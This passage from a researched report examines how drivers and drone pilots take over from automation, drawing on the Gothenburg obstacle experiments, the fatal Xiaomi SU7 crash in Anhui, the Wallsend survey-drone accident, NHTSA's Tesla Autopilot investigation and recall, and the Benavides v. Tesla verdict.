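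*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up and analyses video of the same 76 drivers. The participants supervised a Volvo XC90 for half an hour near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat acted as the automation, so the car appeared to drive itself very reliably.

The experimenters told the participants to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary. They explained that the system had limitations and gave examples, including objects in the lane. Sixty of the participants had classroom training. All participants got a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. Thirty also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

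The obstacle was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car:

| Time before reaching the obstacle | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11 s | The obstacle comes into view over a crest, 206 metres away |
| About 8 s | The car ahead hides it again |
| About 3.5 s | The car ahead starts to move out of the lane |
| 2.5 to 3 s | The obstacle is in full view again |

The test car neither braked nor warned the driver. By the formula above, a driver at 70 km/h who first noticed the obstacle from 60 metres away would have had only about 1.9 seconds to start braking at full force. Most drivers noticed something much earlier, and half showed visible surprise at least seven seconds before reaching the obstacle. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

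The drivers who crashed acted late or not at all. About a third of them never touched the wheel, around half never began to steer, and none braked. Everyone who avoided the obstacle had touched the wheel and begun to steer at least a second before reaching the obstacle.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no visible difference to the crash rate. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%). Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a crash rate about 17 percentage points lower with the requirement to one 25 points higher, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But the drivers who had to hold the wheel didn't start steering any earlier.

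Eight of the 30 drivers who faced the inflatable car hit it, about the same proportion as for the garbage bag, so people choosing to drive over the bag can't explain the result.

Drivers' expectations better explain who crashed. Afterwards, each driver rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, even though they had heard it might not.

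Drivers gave these ratings after they knew the outcome, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may find it easier to say "I trusted the car" than "I froze", so the link with trust is probably somewhat exaggerated. But the video, which doesn't depend on drivers' memory, also shows them watching the obstacle for several seconds without acting.

Pipkorn and colleagues' analysis doesn't include people driving by hand, so it can't show how many of the 21 drivers would have crashed without the automation. The drivers' mistake in these crashes was taking over too late or not at all. In an accident record, the 10 or so who never steered would count as crashing with the automation on, while the 11 who steered too late might count as crashing after a takeover, although both groups made the same mistake.

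### What an attention check can miss

A car can check attention with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or a sensor that detects hands on the wheel. Almost all of the drivers who crashed in Gothenburg would have passed the camera check in the last seconds before impact, and those who were also holding the wheel would have passed both. They didn't understand that the car wasn't going to act, which neither device can measure. Reminders kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but didn't correct their belief that the car would act.

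In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using Level 2 automation began their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers, and closer to a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed. But the researchers found only one difference in how soon the two groups first looked at a hazard, and they suspect it was a statistical fluke.

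Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must take an active part. Most of them worked for Volvo, which sells driver assistance, so they had no obvious interest in finding that their training and reminders had failed.

Monitoring drivers' attention over time looks more promising than checking whether their eyes are on the road at a given moment. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead in the half hour before the obstacle appeared. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, by Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, uses such patterns in an algorithm that could detect disengaged drivers and then reduce or switch off the assistance. But the patterns came from drivers in the same experiments, so it is less certain how well they would predict other people's crashes.

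Having hands on the wheel could also matter more when the automation steers wrongly than when it fails to avoid an obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues mention an experiment in which drivers responded better to a car drifting out of its lane if the system required them to put their hands on the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road.

An explicit takeover request seems to help most. In test-track trials where the car issued one before the same kind of event, no driver crashed. But a system can issue a request only if it detects that the driver needs to take over, and the Gothenburg drivers faced an obstacle that their car supposedly couldn't detect.

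### Takeovers that the automation didn't need

To measure unnecessary interventions, an experimenter has to stage an event that the automation handles correctly and leave people free to intervene. Few experiments do this. In one on an American test track, 36 people rode in a car that seemed to drive itself and that braked or steered to avoid a box in its lane. Most looked at the box and let the car avoid it, and those who intervened did so safely.

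That is mild evidence against the idea that people habitually interrupt a correct manoeuvre, at least after a short, uneventful ride. The trust that stopped the Gothenburg drivers from taking over when they should have may also keep others from taking over unnecessarily. It would be hard to reduce one mistake without increasing the other unless drivers can tell which situations the car can handle.

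People do less well when they have no choice about taking over. In experiments, drivers who had to take over while the car was braking for a hazard tended to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily. Those who had to take over during an emergency lane change tended to leave their lane unsafely or hit an obstacle. These results suggest that interrupting a manoeuvre is risky, as the crew of Watchkeeper WK050 also found, but they don't show how often people would choose to do it.

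There appears to be no comparable set of experiments on takeover time or unnecessary takeovers for remote pilots. The nearest measurement is Williams's finding that Predator pilots took about seven seconds to switch off the autopilot through its menus. Noticing a problem and deciding what to do would take additional time. Signal delay also lengthens the takeover. If the picture takes a second to reach the pilot and the command takes another second to reach the drone, every takeover is delayed by two seconds.

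### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Participants can't get hurt in a simulator, so they may not hurry as they would on a road. Zhang and colleagues think simulator experiments may still show which conditions make people take over faster or slower, even if the measured times are inaccurate.

Results from test tracks suggest that the effects of automation on driving after a takeover may be smaller than simulator studies found. In one experiment, drivers received a takeover request before the car ahead moved aside to reveal road works. All switched off the automation well before they reached the road works, and they began to steer no later than people driving by hand. They drove slightly faster and accelerated slightly harder after using automation, but these effects were smaller than in earlier simulator studies. The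 early warning may explain part of the difference.

On ordinary roads, drivers also take over without being asked. Many of the drivers in Wang and Zhou's recordings had begun to brake or steer before the system disengaged. Because they chose when to take over, the time from a request to the first input doesn't apply to them. They were probably better prepared than somebody looking up from a tablet, but they may also have misjudged the danger, an error that experiments with a real obstacle can't detect.

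Crash data from real roads can't supply the missing times. NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, classifies crashes of automated cars by whether a safety driver was present and had switched the system off. Most of the crashes in which a car drove forwards into a stationary object or something similar (88) happened with no safety driver in the car to take over. Another 14 happened with a safety driver and the system on, and 5 after a safety driver had intentionally switched it off. These counts don't show which of the three situations is safest without the distance driven in each.

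## Control returned seconds before impact in a Xiaomi car and a survey drone

Gold and colleagues gave drivers five or seven seconds to respond to a crash ahead. On 29 March 2025, the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 on a motorway in Anhui, eastern China, got a warning roughly two to four seconds before the car hit a concrete barrier. She took over about a second later, and all three people in the car died.

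In December 2019, a survey drone at Wallsend, in north-east England, lost its automatic flight modes, and its pilot needed to fly it by hand. The pilot never moved the sticks, and the drone drifted for 75 seconds before hitting a house. In both accidents, problems with the machine determined when a person had to act.

### The last seconds in Anhui

The SU7 is an electric saloon from the smartphone maker Xiaomi. On motorways, its Navigate on Autopilot (NOA) feature controls speed, changes lanes and takes slip roads, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. NOA is a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road the whole time. The car that crashed was the standard version, which has no lidar (laser ranging), as TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* reports.

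Roadworks had closed part of the motorway and sent traffic into the opposite carriageway. On 1 April, Xiaomi published a summary of the car's data, which Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, gives in English:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver activates NOA, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the steering wheel |
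| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering 22.06 degrees left with the brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The steering is 1.06 degrees right and the brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | The car hits the barrier |
| 22:44:28 | The automatic emergency call starts |

NOA had been on for 17 minutes when the obstacle warning came. According to Fortune (2025), the driver apparently hadn't been holding the wheel earlier in the drive. The last reminder to hold it came more than seven minutes before the crash, so it doesn't show where her hands or eyes were when the barrier came into view.

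She took over about one second after the car warned her, well below the average of 2.72 seconds in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled. Xiaomi gives times only in whole seconds, so the true figure could be close to two seconds. She may also have seen the barrier before the warning. She steered left. The diversion probably led that way, because traffic in China keeps to the right.

In *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), from the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, a professional test driver who had tested nearly every system on the market described a more successful takeover. He was travelling at 90 km/h when he noticed a "slow" sign that had lost most of its lettering, leaving a ring of flashing red lights. He guessed that the software would mistake it for a red traffic light and put his foot on the accelerator, ready to override the car. When it braked hard, he did so almost immediately and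 avoided a possible rear-end collision.

### Whether the car could have stopped

At 116 km/h (32.2 metres per second), the formula for the minimum time budget adds 2.0 seconds for full braking at 8 m/s² to the takeover time. A driver who took one second to respond would therefore need a warning three seconds before the obstacle, measured at constant speed, and one who took 2.5 seconds would need 4.5 seconds, or 145 metres.

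Xiaomi's summary doesn't establish how much time this driver had, and news outlets have interpreted the two-second window for the impact differently. KrASIA puts the crash three seconds after the takeover, while a Chinese newspaper article, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), puts it one second after. The article also places the warning about 64 metres from the barrier. A car travelling at 116 km/h covers that distance in two seconds, so the figure was probably calculated rather than measured.

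The following estimates assume that the car slowed evenly from 116 to 97 km/h, the last speed Xiaomi gave. They compare full braking by the driver one second after the warning with full braking by the car at the moment of the warning.

| Time from warning to impact | Distance to the barrier at the warning | Driver brakes fully after one second | Car brakes fully at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | Hits at about 89 km/h | Hits at about 34 km/h |
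| 3 s | 89 m | Hits at about 42 km/h | Stops in time |
| 4 s | 118 m | Stops with about 21 m to spare | Stops in time |

If the driver had only two seconds, perfect braking would have lowered the impact speed by about 8 km/h, but with four seconds she could have stopped, and braking too gently would have been a serious mistake. The uncertainty is wider than the table shows, because the times are in whole seconds and the actual gap could be anywhere from just over one second to almost five.

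The speeds give some reason to favour a short gap. Losing 19 km/h over four seconds means an average deceleration of only 1.3 m/s², about a sixth of full braking. That seems low for a car that had started to slow by itself and whose driver then pressed the brake pedal about a third of the way. Over two seconds, the average would be 2.6 m/s², which is more plausible. But pedal position is only a rough guide to braking force. Wenxuecity (2025) also describes 97 km/h as the last speed the system confirmed, so the car may have been going more slowly when it hit the barrier.

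The table's final column shows how much an automatic emergency stop might have achieved. The SU7 had automatic emergency braking, but the Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报) reports in *小米SU7事故后* (2025) that it didn't activate. According to the same article, Xiaomi said the system doesn't respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones and animals. That list doesn't mention concrete barriers, so it doesn't fully explain why the braking didn't activate.

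NOA had begun to slow the car before the driver intervened, but Xiaomi's summary doesn't show how hard it was braking or what it would have done next. A simulation of the crash without the takeover would need both. If NOA was about to brake at full force, the car might have crashed at a much lower speed without the takeover, but if it was only slowing gently, the driver probably did more than the software would have.

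Her steering could also have changed what the car hit. Neither the warning of an "obstacle ahead" nor Xiaomi's published summary identifies the obstacle. The car struck concrete at the opening where traffic crossed to the other carriageway. If lighter barriers closed the lane ahead, steering left may have caused the car to hit concrete instead. But if the concrete was already directly ahead, steering was a sensible attempt to avoid it. Xiaomi's summary includes neither a plan of the roadworks nor the car's path, and both would be needed to tell which happened.

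### Evidence from one company

The speeds, warnings, steering angles and pedal positions all come from Xiaomi. Shen, writing for the news site Jiemian, reports that a company team travelled to the city of Tongling on 30 March to help the police recover the data. Xiaomi said it gave the police the driving and system records the next day. The police could therefore check the summary against the records, but outsiders cannot.

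Xiaomi has an interest in showing that a person was in control at impact. The driver is generally responsible when using a Level 2 system, but the Southern Metropolis Daily reported that Chinese law didn't specify who was responsible when a system requested a takeover and the driver responded too late. The car's owner, who was engaged to one of the victims, told reporters he doubted the company's account. An expert quoted by the newspaper wanted manufacturers to upload takeover times and emergency-braking records in real time and a third party to hold the data.

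Still, the summary is unflattering to Xiaomi, since it shows a car approaching a barrier at motorway speed and giving a warning that was probably too late for most drivers to stop. If Xiaomi had invented a favourable timeline, it would presumably have put the warning earlier. The summary's main weakness is that it omits details, especially the distance to the barrier and how hard the car braked on its own.

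The police had published no findings on the Anhui crash by 7 April 2025, according to 上观新闻, and no official finding or court judgment on its cause appears to be public as of October 2026. Road accident reports in China are usually not made public, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*. The official findings in that article are about a different SU7, which crashed in Chengdu in October 2025 at 167 km/h. Police suspected the driver was drunk.

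The Anhui crash led Chinese regulators to tighten the rules for driver-assistance systems, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). In March 2026, Xiaomi unveiled a new SU7 with hardware upgrades meant to address public concern about the limits of these systems, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Revamps SU7 With Safety Upgrades After Fatal Crashes* (2026). These changes aren't evidence of what caused the crash, since a company may upgrade a car to reassure buyers.

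### A drone that nobody flew

The Wallsend accident is much better documented. AAIB's *DJI M600 Pro* (2020) draws on the drone's recorded data and interviews with its crew. The DJI M600 Pro had six rotors and weighed 12.8 kilograms with its camera. On 13 December 2019, it was surveying a construction site and had completed three flights that day. On the next flight, it was due to take off, follow a programmed route and land, all automatically. The pilot held the controller, and an observer who was also a qualified drone pilot stood nearby.

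The drone was about 65 feet above the ground when the controller displayed a GPS-compass error. The drone used satellite positioning, motion sensors and a magnetic compass to hold its position and navigate, and the compass heading no longer matched the heading calculated from satellite data. The manufacturer attributed the mismatch to interference, but the AAIB couldn't identify the source.

The mismatch made the drone revert to attitude mode, in which it stays level and keeps its altitude but doesn't hold its position. The pilot has to hold it in place with the controller's two sticks, or it drifts with the wind, which was blowing at about 13 knots.

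The change surprised the pilot and the observer. The pilot selected the return-to-home function several times, but it had no effect because it needed the navigation data the drone had just lost. Within about ten seconds, the drone had drifted roughly 67 metres and disappeared behind a line of trees.

The drone crossed an industrial area towards rising ground, hit the roof of a house 75 seconds after the error and fell into the back garden, where there was nobody. The AAIB estimated that an object of more than 2 kilograms falling from the roof could have killed someone wearing a hard hat.

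The radio link worked throughout the flight and the drone would have responded to the sticks, but the pilot did not take over after the automation handed back control. The pilot had only about ten of the 75 seconds to act effectively, because once the drone was behind the trees, the pilot couldn't judge its position, heading or height, and the AAIB thought a safe landing was unlikely over such a built-up area.

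That should have been enough time for a pilot who recognised the problem at once. The procedure in the operator's manual was to call out the mode, hold the drone in a hover to check that the pilot could control it, and then bring it back. The pilot instead used up the time by repeatedly pressing return-to-home.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau described the same problem after a compass failure on another DJI drone, an Inspire 2. It found that the failure had disabled the automatic return meant to prevent a fly-away. It warned that fly-aways are "not rare" and that a pilot may have only a few seconds to respond. Switching to attitude mode might have helped the Inspire's pilot regain control. The Wallsend drone had already switched to that mode by itself, so its pilot only had to use the sticks.

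### Lost practice or a missed handover

The Wallsend pilot had 44 hours of flying experience, including 6 on the M600 Pro. The pilot and the observer had trained in late 2018, when they practised attitude mode and emergencies such as a fly-away. They had also taken an extra day of training that their permission didn't require. Since then, they had flown often but mostly in automatic modes, and neither had practised emergencies.

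Under British rules, a pilot needed two hours of flying in the previous three months to renew a commercial permission each year, but the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) didn't require any practice of emergencies or manual flying. The AAIB called manual flying "a perishable skill", and Bainbridge had made a similar argument about plant operators.

An earlier incident complicates that explanation. Some weeks before the accident, a GPS problem had put the same drone into attitude mode, and the pilot had landed it safely. On that flight, the pilot was already steering by hand with help from satellite positioning, and only had to keep steering when that help disappeared. At Wallsend, the pilot had to notice that the automatic flight had ended, give up on return-to-home and start flying manually.

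So the pilot could probably still fly in attitude mode, although one earlier landing is weak evidence and the conditions may have been easier. Having been out of active control seems to explain the accident better than an inability to use the sticks. The accident can't show how well the pilot could fly manually, because the pilot didn't fly manually during it. Practising sudden failures during automatic flights would address the problem more directly than an hour of ordinary manual flying.

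The AAIB's single recommendation asked the CAA to require commercial operators to put regular emergency practice in their operations manuals and to specify how pilots would stay competent at manual control. The CAA accepted and closed the recommendation in its *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2020). Its safety notice only "strongly recommends" that pilots practise emergencies and backup flight modes. But in the same notice, the CAA told operators that their manuals would need to include practice schedules, and it had its inspectors look for these when operators applied for or renewed a permission.

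The regulator's follow-up includes no data on whether pilots then practised more or handled failures better. The operator of the Wallsend drone gave its own pilots refresher training in handling emergencies and flying in attitude mode.

After an accident involving another DJI model, the AAIB later recommended that the CAA make clear that being able to see a drone isn't enough, according to CAA's *AAIB investigation to DJI Matrice M210 Version 1 (UAS, registration n/a)*. Pilots should be able to show that, at the distance they are flying, they can land safely without video or telemetry if the drone stops holding its position. At Wallsend, the trees were so close that even a pilot who met this standard would have had to act within seconds.

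### Whether the takeover mattered

In both accidents, the automation helped least when the person most needed it. The SU7 gave its warning when full braking might already have been too late. The M600 lost its programmed route, its ability to hover in place and its automatic return all at once, because all three relied on the same data. The Predator B at Nogales similarly lost its automatic ignition after its engine stopped.

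However, the two machines behaved differently after the problem appeared. The SU7 kept driving and began to slow, and NOA ended when the driver took over, so her takeover could have interrupted a useful response. The M600 had already abandoned its automatic flight and was drifting downwind, so a pilot who took over would not have interrupted anything useful.

The takeover in Anhui probably came too late to make much difference, at least if the driver had closer to two seconds than four. At its last confirmed speed, the car had lost about 30% of its kinetic energy, partly because of its own braking. The driver's steering is the most plausible way the takeover could have made the crash worse, but there is no public evidence that it did.

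At Wallsend, the pilot's failure to take over contributed to the accident. The interference created the danger, but if the pilot had promptly pushed the stick, the drone would probably have stayed over the site long enough to land safely.

A simple accident count could give the opposite impression, because it would record the Anhui crash as a collision within seconds of a takeover. A crash might look similar if Tesla's Autopilot switched off just before impact. El Safany and Bromfield's rule of treating the first event as the cause would attribute the Wallsend accident to the compass error, with the pilot's inaction only a contributing factor.

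## Tesla drivers who overrode Autopilot without knowing it

The driver in Anhui took over after her car warned her of an obstacle. Some Tesla drivers have taken over the steering without noticing, and their cars then drifted off the road at a steady speed.

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which sets the speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make a Level 2 system, but the driver can turn off one and leave the other on, which makes it easy to lose track of which tasks the car is still handling.

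Most of the evidence comes from an NHTSA investigation that ran from August 2021 to April 2024. The agency opened it after several Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents.

### What NHTSA counted

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which somebody initially alleged that Autopilot was on at the time or shortly before. Investigators used video, crash recorders and data logs for the 446 earlier crashes. They relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts for the other 510, and had video or logs for only some of those.

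| Type of crash | Jan 2018 to Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 to Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using Full Self-Driving Beta, a more capable Tesla system | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
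| Another vehicle was at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. Accidental overrides made up 111 of these, or 24%.

That share doesn't show how often overrides lead to a crash. Tesla usually receives automatic crash data only if an airbag or a similar device fires and the car has a mobile signal and a working antenna. In the United States, airbags open in about 18% of the crashes that police record. Investigators might never have heard about a Tesla that drifted onto a verge and scraped a fence, so the true number of override crashes is probably higher than 111.

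In the largest group, the driver instead failed to take over in time. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could work out the timing. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records, the driver never braked or braked less than a second before impact. Drivers in the Gothenburg experiments, who expected the car to act, behaved much the same way.

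Failing to take over was nearly twice as common in these records as taking over by accident. It was also far more deadly, since all 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal.

### How a nudge switches off the steering

Autosteer ends when the driver turns the wheel with more than a certain force. NHTSA found that the car could then drift out of its lane, or a series of smaller steering inputs could steer it off the road. In both cases the cruise control stayed on.

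The driver may have meant only to correct the car's position slightly, or may have leaned on the wheel while reaching for something. The cruise control still holds the speed, so the driver doesn't feel the car slow down and may relax again, leaving nobody steering.

Tesla's attention check could contribute to unintended overrides. Drivers satisfy the check by keeping their hands on the wheel, but their hands can also supply the force that switches off Autosteer. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes an earlier review of 106 crashes, 43 of which had detailed logs. In 37 of those 43, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

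In 43 of the 55 override crashes investigators studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Geometry explains why there is so little time. If a car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 30 metres per second in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane with a 2-metre shoulder beside it, there are 0.85 metres between the car and each edge of the lane. If the car points one degree away from the lane's direction, it moves sideways at about half a metre per second.

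| Path after Autosteer ends | Car reaches the lane line | Car reaches the far edge of the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, car points 1 degree off | 1.6 s | 5.4 s |
| Straight road, car points 2 degrees off | 0.8 s | 2.7 s |
| Car goes straight on at a bend with a 600-metre radius | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

In experiments, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, usually after a request to do so. A driver who wrongly believes Autosteer is on has to notice the drift and then realise that the car won't correct it. On a bend, even a response within 2.72 seconds would come too late.

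NHTSA also tested other companies' Level 2 systems. These paused automatic steering while the driver turned the wheel and resumed it afterwards without the driver having to do anything else. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from steering at all.

The same nudge in a rival's car would usually have led to a second or two of shared steering, but in a Tesla it turned off the automatic steering until the driver switched it back on. NHTSA accordingly named the driver's lack of engagement, "coupled with the Autopilot system design", as the key contributor. These crashes also differ from a control-position mismatch like the one at Nogales, because no control was in the wrong position before the driver took over.

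### Whether the override caused the crash

The override crashes are good evidence that a takeover can cause an accident on the road. Autosteer was presumably keeping the car in its lane until the driver's input overrode it, and in most cases the car crashed within seconds. The other crash records in California and Phoenix contain few cases with such a direct link between takeover and crash.

NHTSA says only that the drivers "may have" switched off Autosteer unknowingly, and it reports no counterfactual simulations of these crashes. A driver who swerved on purpose to avoid a deer and then lost control would leave a similar record, with a sharp turn of the wheel, cruise control still on and a crash soon afterwards. Investigators could often tell the two apart from video, but they had less of it for the later crashes, so the evidence on the 55 crashes in the detailed analysis is more reliable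 than the evidence on the 56 that followed.

A driver might also have nudged the wheel because Autosteer was already steering too close to the edge of the lane. The override would then have made an existing problem worse, and the automation would be partly at fault.

Even if each of the 111 overrides caused its crash, they would give only limited support to the claim that human intervention is a major source of accidents, because these drivers hadn't decided that they could do better than the software. Telling them to leave the automation alone wouldn't have helped, since they thought they were already doing so.

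### A recall that drivers could decline

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering all 2,031,220 of its US cars with any version of Autopilot. The remedy was a software update. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings in its recall notice.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes, one of which directly addresses mode confusion by letting drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the control instead of two. With this setting on, an accidental steering override ends cruise control along with Autosteer, and the car slows noticeably. The slowdown is meant to help the driver notice that the car has stopped steering.

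The other four changes concern driver attention. Tesla made Autopilot's attention checks stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off motorways, and just after the driver switches Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose access to Autopilot for a week. On the Model 3 and Model Y, Tesla enlarged the attention alert and moved it higher on the central screen, closer to where the driver should be looking.

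Using the car's movement as a warning is sensible, because a driver who isn't looking at the screen can still feel it. It also gives the driver slightly more time and lowers the speed of any crash. But Tesla left the single-pull setting off in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and a driver who doesn't know about the problem has little reason to look. NHTSA's testers also found they could switch the setting off again while driving.

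NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five involved a steering override. Overrides were involved in 25% of the crashes after the update, compared with 24% before it.

With only 20 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 9% to 49%. The share also can't show whether the update reduced crashes. That would require knowing how far updated cars had driven on Autopilot, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide.

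The five override crashes suggest why the remedy fell short. NHTSA's category covers overrides that cancel Autosteer but leave cruise control on, which shouldn't happen with the single-pull setting enabled. These drivers had therefore probably never enabled it or had switched it off. If so, the remedy failed to protect them because the setting was optional, and the crashes aren't evidence that the slowdown fails to alert people.

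NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars had the setting on each week, why it wasn't the default and whether the company had predicted its effect on crashes. According to Fortune (2024), the regulator also asked how the recall dealt with drivers' confusion over whether Autopilot was on. Missy Cummings, who later questioned Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, told the magazine that drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away". She doubted that any monitoring technology could force people to pay attention.

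NHTSA's test centre also had doubts about the driver monitoring. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software.

By late January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure includes all cars that received the software, whether or not their owners chose the new setting. As of October 2026, NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion to its inquiry.

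### A foot on the accelerator in Key Largo

A driver can also override part of Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, which can stop the car from braking automatically while Autosteer keeps steering. This is useful when the system brakes for no good reason, but a driver who forgets about the pedal may expect the car to stop when it won't.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, with his foot on the accelerator. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

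McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. In that case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disagreed about how much responsibility a driver keeps after handing over part of the driving.

CBT News reports that Tesla argued McGee alone was at fault and the car had no defect. By this argument, a driver who presses the accelerator is in control of the car, even while looking for a phone. Carscoops quotes Tesla as saying carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

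The plaintiffs held Tesla responsible for what drivers believed the car could do. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. NHTSA had similarly criticized the name because it thought it suggested that the driver wasn't in control. Other companies tended to use words such as "assist" or "team".

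Both accounts describe part of what happened. McGee controlled the speed, Autosteer steered, and nobody was watching the road. At Level 2, watching the road was McGee's job, whatever he believed. But the plaintiffs only had to show that Tesla had contributed to the crash, not that McGee had done nothing wrong.

In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. CBT News calls the verdict the first by a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

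The jury's percentage divides legal responsibility and isn't an estimate of what would have happened with different software or without McGee's foot on the pedal. If he had lifted his foot, the car could have braked. Stopping from 62 mph at full braking would have taken about 48 metres, so the car would have had to recognise the SUV from at least that far away. The 211 frontal crashes in NHTSA's investigation are a reason to doubt that it would have. The override removed a possible chance of avoiding the crash, but the public evidence doesn't show how good that chance was.

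Later that month, Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). According to Electrek (2026), Tesla complained, among other things, that the jury had heard about Elon Musk's public claims for Autopilot. Electrek also reports that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement. Judge Beth Bloom refused the request in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

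Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a group led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### Control given up in the last second

Autopilot can also disengage without any action by the driver. In its 2022 summary, NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

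A driver can do almost nothing in that time. Full braking for a whole second would slow a car from 108 to about 79 km/h, but people need most of that second, or more, to move a foot to the pedal. The crash would nearly always have happened even if Autopilot had stayed on. NHTSA gives no reason for the late switch-off, and the timing alone doesn't show that Tesla designed it to avoid blame.

These drivers did have time to act before then. Where video was available, the scene ahead had been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. All 11 had their hands on the wheel, and four had received no attention alert since they last switched on Autopilot. The forward collision warning sounded in most of the 16 crashes, but only just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened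 in about half.

A regulator that counted only crashes in which the system was on at impact would miss many of these. It would also miss the accidental overrides, because Autosteer was off by the time the car left the road. Under that rule, a company could lower its crash count by making its system switch off sooner.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, therefore requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it. The order lasts until April 2028, and in May 2026 the agency decided to keep it unchanged while planning a permanent rule, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

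A 30-second window includes all the crashes described here, but also others that have little to do with automation. It would include a driver who switched off Autopilot, drove normally for 25 seconds and then hit a deer, as well as one who took over three seconds before a collision and almost avoided it.

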